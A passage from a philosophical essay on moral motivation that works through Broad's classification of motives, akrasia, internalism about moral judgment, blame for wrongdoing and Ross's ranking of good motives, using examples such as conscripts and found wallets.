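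Suppose that Harold can enlist, keep his job as a clerk, or go to prison for refusing to serve. His duty motive makes him prefer the army to the office. But he thinks that refusing on principle would be nearly as honourable as serving, so his dread of prison makes him prefer the army to prison. Each preference is unmixed, but the two have different sufficient motives. Broad called an agent's total motive unmixed only if the same motive was the sufficient one in every comparison, so he would not call Harold's unmixed.

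This kind of case is hard to see in the 1940 scheme because it uses a single list of motives. A strength of 6 for fear and love of comfort makes sense if the alternative is to stay at home. Fear would count for much less against enlisting if the only alternative were an equally dangerous job in the merchant navy. Anyone who applies the later scheme should therefore first decide which alternative the agent was comparing the act with and, if there were several, repeat the procedure for each one.

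#### Intentional acts without a motive

In 1928 Broad also thought that a person can act intentionally without any motive. This can happen when she acts on a sudden impulse, but also when she looks at several alternatives as wholes and simply prefers one, without picking out anything that makes it better. Her choice then has a cause and is intentional, but Broad thought she had a motive only if she explicitly compared the alternatives in some respect and chose on that basis.

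Güver also thought that people such as doodlers can act intentionally without a motive, but he required less than Broad for a desire to count as a motive. A woman who sees an ice-cream stand and walks straight to it, without comparing it with anything, has a motive on Güver's account because a desire guides what she does, but she has none on Broad's. Farid, who never weighed returning the wallet against keeping it, may be in the same position. If he returned it because he wanted its owner to have it back, he had a motive in Güver's sense but not in Broad's.

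Broad did not repeat this restriction in 1940, when he counted any belief that attracts the agent as a motive-component. The later definition is more useful for sorting everyday actions, since people rarely compare the alternatives point by point. For example, someone who runs into the road to grab a child seems to have a motive even if she did not stop to consider staying on the pavement.

### Whether motives add up

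The sums for the five conscripts depend on each motive having a fixed strength, whatever other motives accompany it, and on the agent doing whatever the larger total favours. Broad stated neither assumption. He spoke of motives that "overcome" others and of their "resultant", the term in mechanics for the single force equivalent to several forces acting together, but he never said that one could find the resultant of a person's motives by addition.

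Real motives may well interfere with one another. Suppose Ivor resents his friends' talk of cowardice so much that it weakens his wish to serve out of duty. With the talk, his duty motive has a strength of 5 and needs help to overcome an opposition of 6. Without the talk, it would have a strength of 8 and be enough alone. It is then unclear whether his duty motive was sufficient. On Broad's definition, a motive is sufficient if it would have been enough "in the absence of" the others, which favours calling Ivor's duty motive sufficient. Someone who wants to know what moved Ivor on the day may prefer to call it insufficient, because at its actual strength it needed help.

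In *Willing and Wanting*, Vogelmann (2021) makes the more radical objection that desires are not forces that move people at all. He argues from cases in which a person has several incentives to do something but acts on only one. For example, someone can decide to do something solely to help another person, while knowing that she will also get something else she wants.

Dev might be such a person. He knows about the reward and would like it, but suppose he returns the wallet only because it is right. If his desires were forces, his wish for the reward would push him in the same direction as his wish to do right, and both would be part of his motive. Vogelmann concludes that people have a will, a capacity to decide which goal to act for, and that desires cannot make this decision for them. On his account, forming an intention means settling on a plan that includes a goal and a way to achieve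 it. Dev's plan has one goal, although he knows that it may also bring him money.

Broad held that an agent acts because of every belief that attracts him to the act, so he would have to count the reward among Dev's motives even if it was superfluous. On Vogelmann's account, the reward need not be a motive at all. Harold could also, on that account, have enlisted purely from duty while disliking the thought of seeming a coward, so purely conscientious actions might be much less rare than Broad supposed.

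Broad could reply that a belief which usually attracts a person may leave him unmoved on a particular occasion. That reply is harder to defend if Dev would gladly have returned the wallet for the reward alone, because Broad would then have to explain why so strong an attraction disappeared when a second motive was present. Broad could also doubt that such cases exist. He warned that people often think their motive is purely moral when it is partly something else, so Dev's assurance that the money played no part is weak evidence. But arguing that the money must have played a part because Dev wanted it assumes that desires are forces, which is the point in dispute.

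Most of Broad's classification survives even if Vogelmann is right, because Broad's tests don't require giving motives strengths or adding them up. With two motives, we only have to ask whether the man would have enlisted from duty alone, and whether he would have enlisted from dislike of seeming cowardly alone. Harold would have enlisted from duty alone but not from the dislike alone, Kenneth from the dislike alone but not from duty alone, Ivor from either alone, and Jack from neither alone. Jack may have decided that the army was worth the danger only if it let him both do right and keep his friends' respect, which doesn't require his two motives to each have a force of 4.

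Vogelmann's objection does show that these answers may be incomplete. Suppose there were two Ivors, each of whom would have enlisted from either motive alone. One decides to go solely because it is right, and the other both for that reason and to impress his friends. They give the same answers to all of Broad's questions about what they would have done, although they acted for different goals. Anyone who accepts that two such men could exist needs to know more than which motives were sufficient and necessary.

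More than two motives raise a further difficulty. With only two, duty is sufficient exactly when the other motive is unnecessary, since taking away the other motive leaves duty alone. With three, duty can be sufficient even though another motive is necessary. For example, a man might be willing to enlist from duty, be so insulted by the offer of a cash bounty that he would refuse, but enlist anyway because his friends would call him a coward. Duty was sufficient, because he would have enlisted if it had been his only motive. His dislike of seeming cowardly was also necessary, because without it the bounty would have kept him at home.

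Assuming that an extra motive in favour of an act never makes the agent less willing to do it rules out this result. Adding up the strengths of the motives satisfies this assumption, but so do weaker rules, such as one on which two motives together are stronger than either alone but weaker than their sum. The list of the insulted man's motives may also be faulty. The bounty attracts him as money and repels him as an insult, so it should appear as a motive both for and against the act, and removing the attraction of the money need not remove the insult.

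Even when motives add up, the tests can give a misleading answer when there are three of them. Suppose Maurice has a duty motive, a dislike of seeming cowardly and a wish for army pay, each of strength 4, against an opposition of 6. Any two of these would be enough, so none is necessary, and none is sufficient alone. The 1940 scheme would have no name for his case, just as it has none for Kenneth's. But Kenneth's duty motive was superfluous because another motive was sufficient alone, and Maurice has no such motive. The 1928 term "conjunctively mixed" fits Maurice's case, since he needed two of his motives together, though no particular two.

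## Acting against a moral judgment, or without one

Broad divided conscientious actions finely, but he put everything people do against their moral judgment into one class and almost everything they do without a moral judgment into another. Each class covers very different cases. The first includes both a woman who keeps a wallet with a bad conscience and a man who keeps one, agrees that this is wrong, and does not mind at all. The second includes both someone who picks tea over coffee and a driver who never wonders whether anyone is behind his car.

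### Akrasia

The philosopher J. L. Austin gave the example of a dinner where the ice-cream pudding comes divided into one segment for each person, and he gives in to temptation and takes two. Suppose Nora does the same, although she believes she ought to leave the second segment for the colleague it was meant for. She acts akratically if she meets these conditions:

- She takes the second segment voluntarily.
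- She believes that she could leave it.
- She judges, as she takes it, that she ought to leave it.

The conditions above are Donald Davidson's, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008), with one change. Davidson's last condition is that the agent thinks another act would be better "all things considered", which need not be a moral judgment. Gimbel and Stern, in *Moral Mistakes, Lapses in Judgment, and Fuck-ups*, describe a student who invents a death in the family to get an extension. He knows that lying is wrong but thinks that passing the course matters more. He is akratic by the conditions above, because he acts against his moral judgment, but not by Davidson's, because he does what he thinks best on the whole. Nora, by contrast, does something she herself considers a poor choice.

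The words "as she takes it" also matter, because they exclude some cases of akrasia. In *Two Varieties of Akrasia*, Thero (2024) requires only that the agent held the belief beforehand, and distinguishes two kinds of akrasia by what happens to that belief. In what he calls Greek akrasia, desire interferes with the belief. Nora may decide for the moment that taking two is fine, persuade herself that there will be enough for everyone, or lose sight of her belief. In Augustinian akrasia, she still believes that she should leave the pudding and takes it anyway. Nora meets the last condition only in the Augustinian case. If she has persuaded herself that there will be enough for everyone, she does wrong in the belief that it is permissible, even if her desire led her to that belief.

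Some philosophers have denied that anyone is akratic in the strict sense. R. M. Hare argued that a judgment such as "I ought to leave the pudding" is meant to guide conduct, and that it can do so only if it entails an answer to the question "What shall I do?" He thought that only a command to oneself, "Let me leave it", could answer that question, and that anyone who sincerely accepts such a command carries it out if she can. On this view, if Nora could have left the pudding and did not, she never really judged that she ought to.

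Hare explained apparent cases of akrasia in two ways. Some people are psychologically unable to resist, as he thought Medea was. Others use "ought" in an "inverted-commas" sense, meaning only that most people would say they ought to. Austin's diner, who doesn't snatch or wolf down his food, is a good counterexample to the claim that akratics cannot help it. As Austin wrote, "We often succumb to temptation with calm and even with finesse". There is also no reason to think that everyone who succumbs is merely reporting other people's standards.

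Davidson was certain that akrasia happens, but he also held two principles that seem to rule it out: when people choose between two actions, they want more to do the one they judge better, and if they intentionally do either, they do the one they want more. He reconciled these views by treating an all-things-considered judgment as conditional. Nora judges that leaving the pudding is better given everything she has considered, but she has not concluded outright that it is better. Similarly, a detective can agree that all his evidence points to a suspect without concluding that the suspect is guilty.

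Michael Bratman replied to Davidson with the case of Sam, who is deep into a bottle of wine when a friend reminds him that he has to get up early. Sam agrees without reservation that it would be best to abstain, but keeps drinking. He seems to have reached the outright conclusion that Davidson thought an akratic never reaches. Such cases are ordinary enough that a theory that rules them out is probably wrong.

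### Aristotle's four characters

Translators of Aristotle often use "incontinence" for akrasia. In *Book VII* of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he placed it in a series with virtue, continence and vice. Three of Nora's colleagues can represent the others:

| | Judges | Desires | Does |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Oscar** (virtue) | He ought to take one segment | One segment | Takes one |
| **Petra** (continence) | She ought to take one segment | A second, badly | Takes one |
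| **Nora** (incontinence) | She ought to take one segment | A second, badly | Takes two |
| **Quentin** (vice) | One should always pursue the pleasure at hand | A second, perhaps only mildly | Takes two |

Oscar and Petra differ only in what they want. Nora is like Petra except that she acts differently. Quentin does the same as Nora, but he follows his moral judgment, so Broad would not call his action contra-conscientious.

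Aristotle held that Petra's desires must be both strong and bad, because there is nothing admirable about resisting weak ones. But he called only people like Oscar virtuous, because they take no pleasure in what reason forbids. Kant thought that obstacles make a good will easier to see, so he would have learned more from Petra. *Moral Judgments and Motivation* (Vigani, 2016) cites some evidence that people like Oscar exist. In a study of adults with exceptional moral commitment, participants reported that getting themselves to act morally took no effort and that they felt they simply had to. But these are self-reports, and people who have resisted temptation for years may no longer notice that they are doing it.

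Aristotle also tried to explain how Nora can know better and still act as she does. He thought that appetite leaves her with knowledge only in the way a drunk man has it. She may say "I really shouldn't", but a drunk man can likewise recite the verses of Empedocles without understanding them. She no longer fully grasps the particular judgment about the pudding in front of her, and Aristotle conceded that Socrates was to that extent right to think that people do wrong only through ignorance. On this explanation, Nora's akrasia is Greek in Thero's sense, and it is doubtful whether she acts against anything she fully judges at the time.

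Unlike Quentin, Nora will regret what she did. Aristotle considered the objection that Quentin is nevertheless easier to reform, since changing his conviction would change his behaviour, while Nora already has the right conviction and acts against it. He answered that Quentin is mistaken about what is worth pursuing, which people learn from good upbringing and habit, if at all, and cannot learn from argument.

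Elif, who gave back the wallet although she thought she ought to keep the money for her children, fits none of the four descriptions. Aristotle discussed a similar case from Sophocles, in which Neoptolemus agrees to tell a lie but abandons the plan because lying pains him. Some sophists had argued from such cases that folly combined with incontinence is virtue, since a person who judges badly and then acts against that judgment will do right. Aristotle replied that incontinence, strictly speaking, means abandoning a true judgment for a base pleasure. He would therefore not have called Elif incontinent, although she is akratic by the conditions above.

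Arpaly describes Emily, who has always thought she should finish a doctorate in chemistry but drops out on impulse because she is restless and sad. Davidson would have called Emily irrational, because she acted against her own judgment about what she had most reason to do. Arpaly thinks she acts rationally without knowing it, because her talents lie elsewhere and her feelings reflect that. A defender of Davidson can reply that Emily still reasoned badly, since she ignored her own conclusion. These verdicts are compatible, because Arpaly's is about whether Emily had good reasons to leave and the defender's is about how she got from her reasons to her action.

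### Judging that an act is wrong and not caring

Nora felt some pull towards leaving the pudding, but her greed was stronger. Rufus finds a wallet, agrees that it would be wrong to keep it, explains why as well as anyone could, and keeps it without any reluctance. He is neither depressed nor confused. Philosophers call someone like this an amoralist, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* describes the amoralist as apparently rational and strong-willed but "utterly indifferent".

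Whether Rufus is possible depends on how moral judgments are connected to motivation. Internalists hold that anyone who genuinely thinks she morally ought to do something is motivated to some degree to do it, by the nature of the judgment (Kauppinen 2010, *Moral Judgment and Volitional Incapacity*). In Broad's terms, the belief that an act is right is then always a motive-component. Externalists think the motivation comes from a separate desire, such as the wish to do right, which most people happen to have and Rufus lacks. Both sides can accept that Nora is possible, because internalists require only some motivation, which a stronger desire can defeat.

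An internalist would say that Rufus uses moral words without making a moral judgment. He may be using "wrong" in what Hare calls the inverted-commas sense, to report what other people condemn. Kauppinen adds that, if externalists were right, a community could talk about right and wrong without this ever affecting what anyone did. He finds it more natural to say that these people are trying to make moral judgments and failing.

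He also borrows an argument from Michael Smith. If only a general wish to do right connects judgment with action, a person who comes to believe she should help the poor will care about them merely as a means of doing right. Smith thought this made morality look like a fetish. But Smith's argument is about how good people are motivated, and it doesn't settle whether someone like Rufus could exist. An externalist could also reply that the person's new belief draws on sympathies she already had.

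Rufus can apply moral words to new cases, spot a bad moral argument and predict what will make others indignant. Externalists think this competence is enough for him to have the belief. Bromwich (2013) notes that they also cite psychopaths and depressives as real examples.

Kauppinen's own examples suggest that the depressives are a poor choice. In them, Michelle, a member of the wartime Resistance, believes she has a duty to carry a message across an occupied town. In one version, she hears an armoured car and is too frightened to open the door. In another, she is so depressed that she swears she will go but cannot get her legs to move. In a third, she has become so terrified of open spaces that she cannot even form the intention to leave. Michelle is not indifferent in any of these versions. The third matters for internalists who hold that judging what one ought to do is the same as deciding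 to do it, because Michelle has settled what she should do but cannot decide to do it. Kauppinen concludes that a moral judgment rationally commits a person to being motivated, which allows for people whose motivation fails because something has gone wrong with them.

The argument over Rufus has stalled. *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?* reports that internalists describe someone who uses moral language without being moved and expect readers to deny that she makes a moral judgment, while externalists reply that they can conceive of someone who makes a moral judgment and is not moved. Vigani points out that most people have intuitions of both kinds, and suggests that the term "moral judgment" is too broad. A student who concludes in class that it would be right to push a man off a footbridge to save five others need not feel any urge to push, because the case is hypothetical.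 Vigani thinks that if any moral judgment necessarily motivates, it is the judgment that I ought to do this, here and now.

Her suggestion rules out many easy counterexamples, but not Rufus, who has the wallet in his hand. If strict internalists are right, no one judges an act wrong and feels nothing against it, and Rufus belongs with those who make no moral judgment of their own. On a view like Kauppinen's, such people may exist, but each of them is irrational or impaired. For externalists, a healthy and clear-headed amoralist is possible, and whether one exists is an empirical question. Psychopaths do not settle the dispute, because an internalist can ask whether a psychopath who calls theft wrong means more than that other people forbid it.

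It seems best to keep the class and leave open whether it has members. The two sides agree about what Rufus says, does and feels, and disagree only about whether to call one of his states a belief that keeping the wallet is wrong. But the dispute also affects how we classify people who do the right thing. Carla judged that she ought to return the wallet and returned it for the reward. If internalists are right, her judgment must have motivated her at least slightly, so she had two motives, like the conscript Kenneth. If externalists are right, the reward may have been her only motive.

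### Acting without a moral judgment

Farid found a wallet and returned it without thinking about right or wrong. He may have done so from habit. A person may have this habit because he decided years ago that he should always return what he finds, or because his parents trained him to. In both cases he returns the wallet without making a moral judgment at the time, but only the first habit comes from a moral judgment he made earlier.

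Impulsive acts resemble akrasia. Aristotle distinguished weak incontinence, in which people deliberate and then act against their conclusion, from hasty incontinence, in which they act before deliberating. A hot-tempered man who hits someone may believe in general that hitting people is wrong, but he makes no judgment about this blow, so he fails the last condition for akrasia, although he will regret the blow as much as any akratic. Aristotle thought that such people can often resist if they see the temptation coming, much as it is hard to tickle someone who is ready for it. If so, the man would not have hit anyone if he had first stopped and judged it wrong.

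The choice between tea and coffee is morally indifferent, but "indifferent" describes the act, not the agent's state of mind. A person may choose tea without thinking about it, or after concluding that either is permissible. He may also act without thinking when the choice is not morally indifferent.

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt described the "wanton," who does not care which of his desires he acts on. Most people have desires about their desires. An unwilling drug addict wants the drug, but he also wants to act on his desire to stay clean, and he feels defeated when he doesn't. A wanton may have the same two conflicting desires but does not care which one moves him to act. Frankfurt counted young children and all nonhuman animals as wantons, and he thought an adult could be one too. Such an adult might reason very well about how to get what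 he wants without ever asking which of his desires he would like to act on.

Failing to reflect on one occasion does not make Farid a wanton. A wanton can also have moral beliefs, since Frankfurt defined him by his not caring which of his desires prevails. He could believe that stealing is wrong and even be attracted by the thought of doing right, as he is attracted by the drug. If that attraction happened to be the strongest, he would do right because it is right, and Broad's tests would class him with the conscientious as long as he had reflected honestly about his duty. Some readers will think that he deserves less credit than Ada, who presumably wants her wish to do right to prevail. Broad's scheme does not capture that difference, because it classifies an agent by what his motives would have produced and not by whether he wanted any of them to prevail.

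#### When not thinking is a fault

Nobody blames Farid for not thinking about morality, since he missed nothing that mattered. Gimbel and Stern describe a driver who reverses without checking the mirror and hits a neighbour who is tying his shoe. The driver had no belief, true or false, about whether the way was clear, because he never considered the question. In *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds*, Tal and Tierney (2023) discuss a similar person, who votes for a dangerous politician without bothering to find out about the candidates. They argue that such wrongs are no accident, because they result from a lack of moral concern that is likely to lead the person to do similar things again.

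Failing to consider morality therefore seems to be a fault when the agent could easily have seen that something was at stake and would have looked if he had cared enough. This explains why a person can blamelessly choose tea without reflection but not reverse a car that way. The fault can also come before the act. A man who is drunk or in a rage may be unable to think about right and wrong, but he may have been able to stop earlier, for instance at the third glass. Aquinas, as Thero interprets him, similarly blamed the akratic mainly for letting a desire grow until it took up nearly all of his attention.

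Lack of concern does not explain every case, however. A devoted but exhausted mother may forget for a moment to check the mirror. If she is to blame, it is for being careless despite her concern for others.

### Wrong acts sorted by motive

People do wrong while believing that the act is right, despite believing that it is wrong, or because it is wrong. Gimbel and Stern sort ethical errors into two "kingdoms" according to the agent's judgment. In one, the agents did not mean to violate morality. Their errors include moral mistakes, getting carried away, and culpable ignorance. In the other, the agents knew they were doing wrong. Some made an excuse for themselves, some dismissed morality as irrelevant, and some broke a moral rule for a cause, like the protesters who threw soup at van Gogh's *Sunflowers*. The rest betrayed a commitment that was part of their identity, like a colleague of the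 two philosophers who announced a boycott of a fast-food chain and then ate there.

Their division does not work well for agents who get carried away. They describe such an agent as wrongly believing that the act is permissible, but one of their examples, the traumatised pilot in the film *Airplane!*, at first refuses to land the plane although he knows that he should. He belongs with the weak and frightened Michelles. The driver who never checked the mirror is also in the first kingdom, although he had no belief about whether his act was right. He would fit better in a third kingdom, for people who made no moral judgment.

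Wrongs done in the belief that they are right can be nearly blameless. In one of Gimbel and Stern's examples, a party guest hears the president of a college announce that he will drive home drunk, so the guest lets down the tyres of the car in the president's parking space, which turns out to be the caterer's. Gimbel and Stern think the guest deserves condemnation despite his good evidence and good intentions. Tal and Tierney hold that wrongs from non-culpable ignorance do not discredit the agent, which seems more accurate. The guest owes the caterer an apology and help reinflating the tyres, but he can owe these without deserving blame. A grandparent who throws a gay grandchild out of the family from a sense of righteousness is much more blameworthy, because he never asked whether the rule he grew up with was true.

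Tal and Tierney call the discredit an agent deserves for doing wrong "moral counterworth". It is the opposite of moral worth, and they argue that it too depends on motive. Cecile, Sebastian and Isabelle each reveal a friend's embarrassing secret at a party, knowing that it is wrong. Cecile gives in to her desire to be the centre of attention, and Sebastian wants to humiliate his friend, but neither wishes to do wrong. Isabelle wants attention too, but she also wants to tell the secret because telling it is wrong.

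Tal and Tierney judge that Sebastian and Isabelle are both much more blameworthy than Cecile. Sebastian's case suggests that the agent's aim in doing wrong affects blame. Arpaly's theory of blame explains this well, because Cecile lacks good will towards her friend, while Sebastian has ill will. Isabelle's case suggests that the agent's attitude to wrongness itself also matters. Arpaly's theory has more trouble explaining this, because she holds that only a person's response to the features that make an act wrong, such as the friend's humiliation, affects blame.

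However, Cecile and Isabelle differ in two ways. Isabelle wants to do wrong, and she lacks Cecile's wish not to. To separate the effects of these differences, we can imagine an amoralist at the party who knows that telling is wrong, does not care either way, and tells for the attention. If he is as bad as Isabelle, her desire to do wrong adds nothing, and Cecile's reluctance makes her less bad. If he is only as bad as Cecile, all of the difference comes from Isabelle's desire. He probably falls somewhere between them, but in all three cases the agent's attitude to wrongness affects how much blame she deserves, which is all that Tal and Tierney need to show.

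A critic could also say that Isabelle's character is worse, rather than her action. Tal and Tierney answer that people would still blame her more if all three had the same character and moral record up to that evening. They admit that this kind of explanation is very hard to rule out.

It is a separate question whether anyone really acts like Isabelle. The best-known example is Augustine, who confessed to stealing pears from a neighbour's tree as a boy and wrote, as Thero reports, that he delighted in the theft because it was wicked. Gimbel and Stern have no class for him. Their nearest case is a rich woman who shoplifts for the thrill, and it is unclear whether she enjoys doing wrong or only the risk of getting caught. An internalist may doubt that a person who truly judges an act wrong could be attracted by its wrongness. But the same feature of an act can both attract and repel someone,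 as the cash bounty did the insulted conscript, so the wickedness of the theft could have tempted Augustine more than it put him off.

From these cases, Tal and Tierney infer that credit for right acts also depends on what the agent was after and on the agent's attitude to rightness. They assume that credit and blame work alike, which an experiment by Joshua Knobe may seem to contradict. In the experiment's scenario, a company chairman hears that a profitable programme will also affect the environment, says that he does not care at all about that effect, and approves the programme purely for profit. People tend to say that he harmed the environment intentionally if the effect is bad, but not that he helped it intentionally if the effect is good. Some philosophers conclude that a person can deserve blame for an effect he merely foresaw, but deserves credit only for good he deliberately does.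 Tal and Tierney reply that the chairman's indifference explains both verdicts, since he deserves blame for ignoring the harm and no credit for a benefit he did not care about.

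## Ross's ranking of good motives

If credit for a right act depends on the agent's aim, some aims may deserve more credit than others. The Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross tried to rank them. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he recognised three good desires: to do one's duty, to bring something good into existence, and to give another being pleasure or spare it pain. In *Moral Goodness*, one of his Gifford Lectures, later published as *Foundations of Ethics* (1939), he extended the list to fourteen motives, including neutral and bad ones.

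Ross applied "moral goodness" to desires, emotions such as sorrow at someone's pain, and settled traits of character, as well as to actions. He thought a desire is just as good when it fails to produce an act only because a stronger desire defeats it or no opportunity arises. He also thought people keep their traits when they are not acting on them, so a brave man is still brave when he is asleep.

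### The order

Ross's fourteen motives form seven pairs, each with a particular and a general version. A mother may want her own child to be happy and care nothing for other children, for example, while someone else wants everyone to be happy. Ross doubted that anyone has ever wanted all other people to suffer or to become wicked, so he left those two motives out of his ranking. The others run from best to worst as follows:

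| Desire | What a finder who returns a wallet might want |
|---|---|
| To do one's duty, all claims considered | To do what he ought to do on the whole |
| To fulfil a particular moral claim | To respect the owner's claim to his property |
| To promote good activity or better character, in oneself or others | To set his son an example of honesty |
| To give others pleasure or spare them pain | To save the owner a sleepless night |
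| To get pleasure for oneself (neutral) | To enjoy spending the reward |
| To make someone suffer (bad) | To let the owner find a cruel letter inside |
| To make someone's character worse (worst) | To tempt a reformed gambler with his own cash |

Ross considered corrupting people worse than hurting them because a good man fears wickedness more than pain, both for himself and for those he loves. For the same reason, he ranked the wish to improve people above the wish to please them. He considered the wish to improve oneself and the wish to improve others equally good, leaving aside any pleasure or credit the agent hopes to get. In both cases, the agent wants something because it is good.

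Ben's place in the table depends on whether he wants the owner to feel relieved, which is a good motive, or wants the pleasure of relieving him, which is a neutral one like Carla's. Ross thought behaviour sometimes reveals the difference, since a person who wants someone else to be happy will stand aside for anyone who can do more to make them happy. If Ben wants the owner to feel relieved, he would gladly hand the wallet to a neighbour who could deliver it sooner.

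### Why duty comes first

Ross ranked the sense of duty as the best motive, and he argued for this from cases where motives conflict. In one case, a man thinks a creditor has a moral claim on his money, but he is also attracted to giving it to charity, which he does not think of as a duty. Ross thought the man plainly acts better if he pays the debt. Giving to charity could be better only if the man thought the needy had a claim on him too, and then a sense of duty would favor both actions.

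Someone could accept this and still think love is the best motive when no thought of duty arises. Ross replied that this is the same kind of love that ranked below duty in the conflict, so it must rank below duty here too.

This reply is weak. A man who gives to charity when he thinks he ought to pay his creditor acts from love, but he also disregards what he believes to be his duty. His act may be worse because of that disregard, rather than because love is a lesser motive. Ben disregards no such duty when he returns the wallet out of sympathy, so the debtor's case does not show how good Ben's motive is.

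Ross had a better argument in his description of the duty motive. He described it as typically a keen sensitivity to other people's rights and interests, not a cold devotion to a principle, and held that people have it in addition to warm feelings. Someone moved by an instinctive love for one person may ignore everybody else, so a sense of duty is plausibly better than that kind of love. But the argument does not show that duty is better than a kindness that takes everyone into account.

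### Motives the agent lacks

The two books differ most on how to judge an act whose agent lacks a motive he should have had. According to Chan's *Acting Solely from Good Motives and the Problem of Indifference*, Ross held in 1930 that only the motives that prompt an act affect its worth, so an act could be bad only if it came from a bad motive. Selfishness was an obvious difficulty for this view, since someone who drives past an accident victim to get to work on time wants only to be punctual, which is not a bad motive.

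Ross proposed in 1930 that a selfish desire can be bad because acting on it prevents the agent from doing his duty or producing something good. Chan objects that this makes an act's worth depend on its results or its wrongness, although Ross thought that worth depended on motive.

In 1939 Ross instead compared the agent with an ideally good man, asking what would have attracted such a man to the act and what would have deterred him. His example is an employer who gives a job to someone he likes, ignoring other candidates' much stronger claims but wishing them no harm. The employer's motive is good, but his act is bad because the injustice should have deterred him. It may be bad even if he thinks he ought to favour his friend. Ross supported the change by imagining a man who never wants to hurt anyone and never does anything for anyone else. If only bad motives could make acts bad, none of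 this man's acts would be bad, even though he would be a very bad man.

Under the new standard, a completely good act must also be right, because someone who responds to every relevant consideration in the right proportion will do the right act. But a right act need not be good, as when a parliamentary candidate pays a poor constituent what he owes him only to avoid a scandal, which is a neutral motive. A wrong act can be very good if the agent cares about almost everything that matters but misses the decisive fact through prejudice or lack of imagination.

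Chan argues that indifference can make even a right act bad. In Chan's example, a father buys his son and daughter equally enjoyable Christmas presents. He loves only his son, and buys his daughter's present only to prevent a tantrum that would bother him. One could reply that only the father's indifference is bad, and that buying the present merely reveals it. Ross could not easily say this, because by 1939 he judged an act by all the concerns it manifests.

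### What a second motive adds

Chan reports that Ross suggested figures in 1930 for valuing a composite motive. An act from duty alone might be worth 10, an act from love alone 8, and an act from both 18, provided that each motive would have sufficed by itself. An overdetermined act can therefore be better than an act from duty alone.

Ross gave no figures in *Moral Goodness*, but he compared two men who do similar acts, one from duty alone and the other from duty and something else. If the duty motive is equally strong in both, and therefore sufficient in both, the result depends on what the other motive is:

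- A good motive, such as the wish to please someone, makes the act better.
- A neutral motive, such as the wish for one's own pleasure, leaves it equally good.
- A bad motive, such as the wish to hurt someone, makes it worse.

When duty is a sufficient motive, adding a lower motive reduces the worth of the act only if the added motive is bad. If Dev's wish to do right was enough by itself, his act is as good as Ada's, even though he also hoped for a reward. Ross believed that Kant would have ranked Dev lower, though Kant gave no example of someone with both motives.

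If the second man's duty motive was not sufficient, Ross thought his act was less good than the first man's. He made no exception for cases where the other motive is good, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier figures. Suppose that the worth a motive contributes is proportional to its strength, and that the second man has nine-tenths of the duty motive he needs and enough sympathy to act on that alone. He scores 9 + 8 = 17, against 10 for the man who acts from duty alone. Ross could say that an insufficient duty motive contributes nothing, which would reduce the score to 8. But then a tiny drop in a man's concern for duty, from just sufficient to just insufficient, would lower his score by the full 10 points. The man who acts from duty alone also seems to lack a sympathy that Ross's ideally good man would have.

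Ross also rejected Kant's view that no motive except duty has moral value. He complained that it made ordinary kindness no better than cruelty. This complaint is unfair to Kant, who thought kindness deserved praise. His other objection was that Kant's view makes sense only if heredity and environment produce all our desires but have no influence on action from duty. Ross's ideally good man has many good motives, as well as a sense of duty strong enough to make him do his duty without them.

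### Whether anyone has a duty to act from a motive

Ross thought duty the best motive, but he denied that anyone has a duty to act from it or from any other motive. On his view, Carla did her duty just as Ada did, and their acts differ only in moral worth. In 1930 he called one type of duty "beneficence" rather than "benevolence" because it is a duty to help people, whatever one's motive. He defended this position at length in another of his Gifford Lectures, *The General Nature of What Is Right*.

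Ross thought that a duty must be something the agent can do here and now. This is one of his reasons for holding that a person can have a duty to do an act, but not to do it from a particular motive. To act from pity, for example, a person must believe that the act would relieve someone's suffering and must want to relieve it, and nobody can produce a belief or a desire on the spot by choosing to have it.

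Another argument applies only to the duty motive. Suppose Ada has a duty to return the wallet from a sense of duty. She must then act on the thought that it is her duty to return the wallet. But that thought is incomplete, because we supposed that her duty is to return it *from a sense of duty*. If we add those words to her thought, they refer to a further thought about her duty, which needs the same correction, and so on forever.

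The philosopher L. A. Reid replied that Ada could have two duties, one to return the wallet and another to use her capacity for acting from duty when she does so. The duty to return the wallet gives her sense of duty a definite object, so no regress begins. Ross was not persuaded, but he had claimed only that the regress shows that acting from duty cannot be anyone's *only* duty. To exclude Reid's additional duty, he returned to the argument from control, which is therefore the most important one. If duty already moves Ada, she chooses only the act, not the motive, and if it does not, she cannot make it move her by choosing.

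That argument is about what people can do at a moment's notice. Ross agreed that they can cultivate motives over time, for example by directing their attention differently or moving to better surroundings. He thought that people have a duty to cultivate the sense of duty, and that a man who pays his debts and tells the truth purely from self-interest has neglected that duty. But he thought people improve their character mainly by doing their other duties, and less by anxiously attending to themselves.

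Ross could say that this is still only a duty to do certain things. If Carla spends a year trying to care more about other people and fails, it seems fair to say that she did what she ought to have done. But duties are often about results that depend on earlier steps. If a man has promised to meet a train at noon and is still in bed fifty miles away at five to twelve, he can no longer get there, but most people would say he has failed in a duty to be there, not merely in a duty to set off. Someone could similarly have a duty to become more sympathetic by next year. Ross's argument rules out only a duty to produce a motive immediately.

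### De Burgh's two kinds of value

The philosopher W. G. de Burgh, who had reviewed *The Right and the Good*, doubted that duty and love of the good belong on one scale. He argued in *Action For Duty's Sake*, from his own Gifford Lectures, that people can value actions in two independent ways, depending on whether the motive is a sense of duty or the desire for something good.

An artist who is tempted to pander to popular taste, and resists because he thinks he ought to, performs an act of moral worth. When he works from pure love of his art, his activity has a different kind of value. De Burgh wrote that this value "may be higher, or it may not; but it is not the same". The artist may be morally to blame for working if he ought to be helping a friend.

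De Burgh also described two ways of going wrong. Some people know their duty and disobey it out of pride or lack of self-control. Others do wrong through misjudgment rather than rebellion, because they mistake a lesser good for a greater one.

If de Burgh is right, adding 10 for duty to 8 for love makes no more sense than adding a weight to a length. Ross could answer that people do compare such motives, as when they say that the debtor should pay his creditor before giving to charity. But de Burgh could agree that duty should prevail in such a conflict, since this tells us what to do and does not imply that love is worth less.

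Part of the disagreement is verbal, since de Burgh followed Kant in using "moral" only for action from duty, and admitted that this strained ordinary usage. But Ross and de Burgh would still disagree when comparing a doctor who devotes years to her patients out of love with a man who writes a thank-you note out of duty. Ross's ranking puts the man's motive higher. Many people would hesitate to agree, and de Burgh's view can explain their hesitation.

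### Broad on affection and rightness

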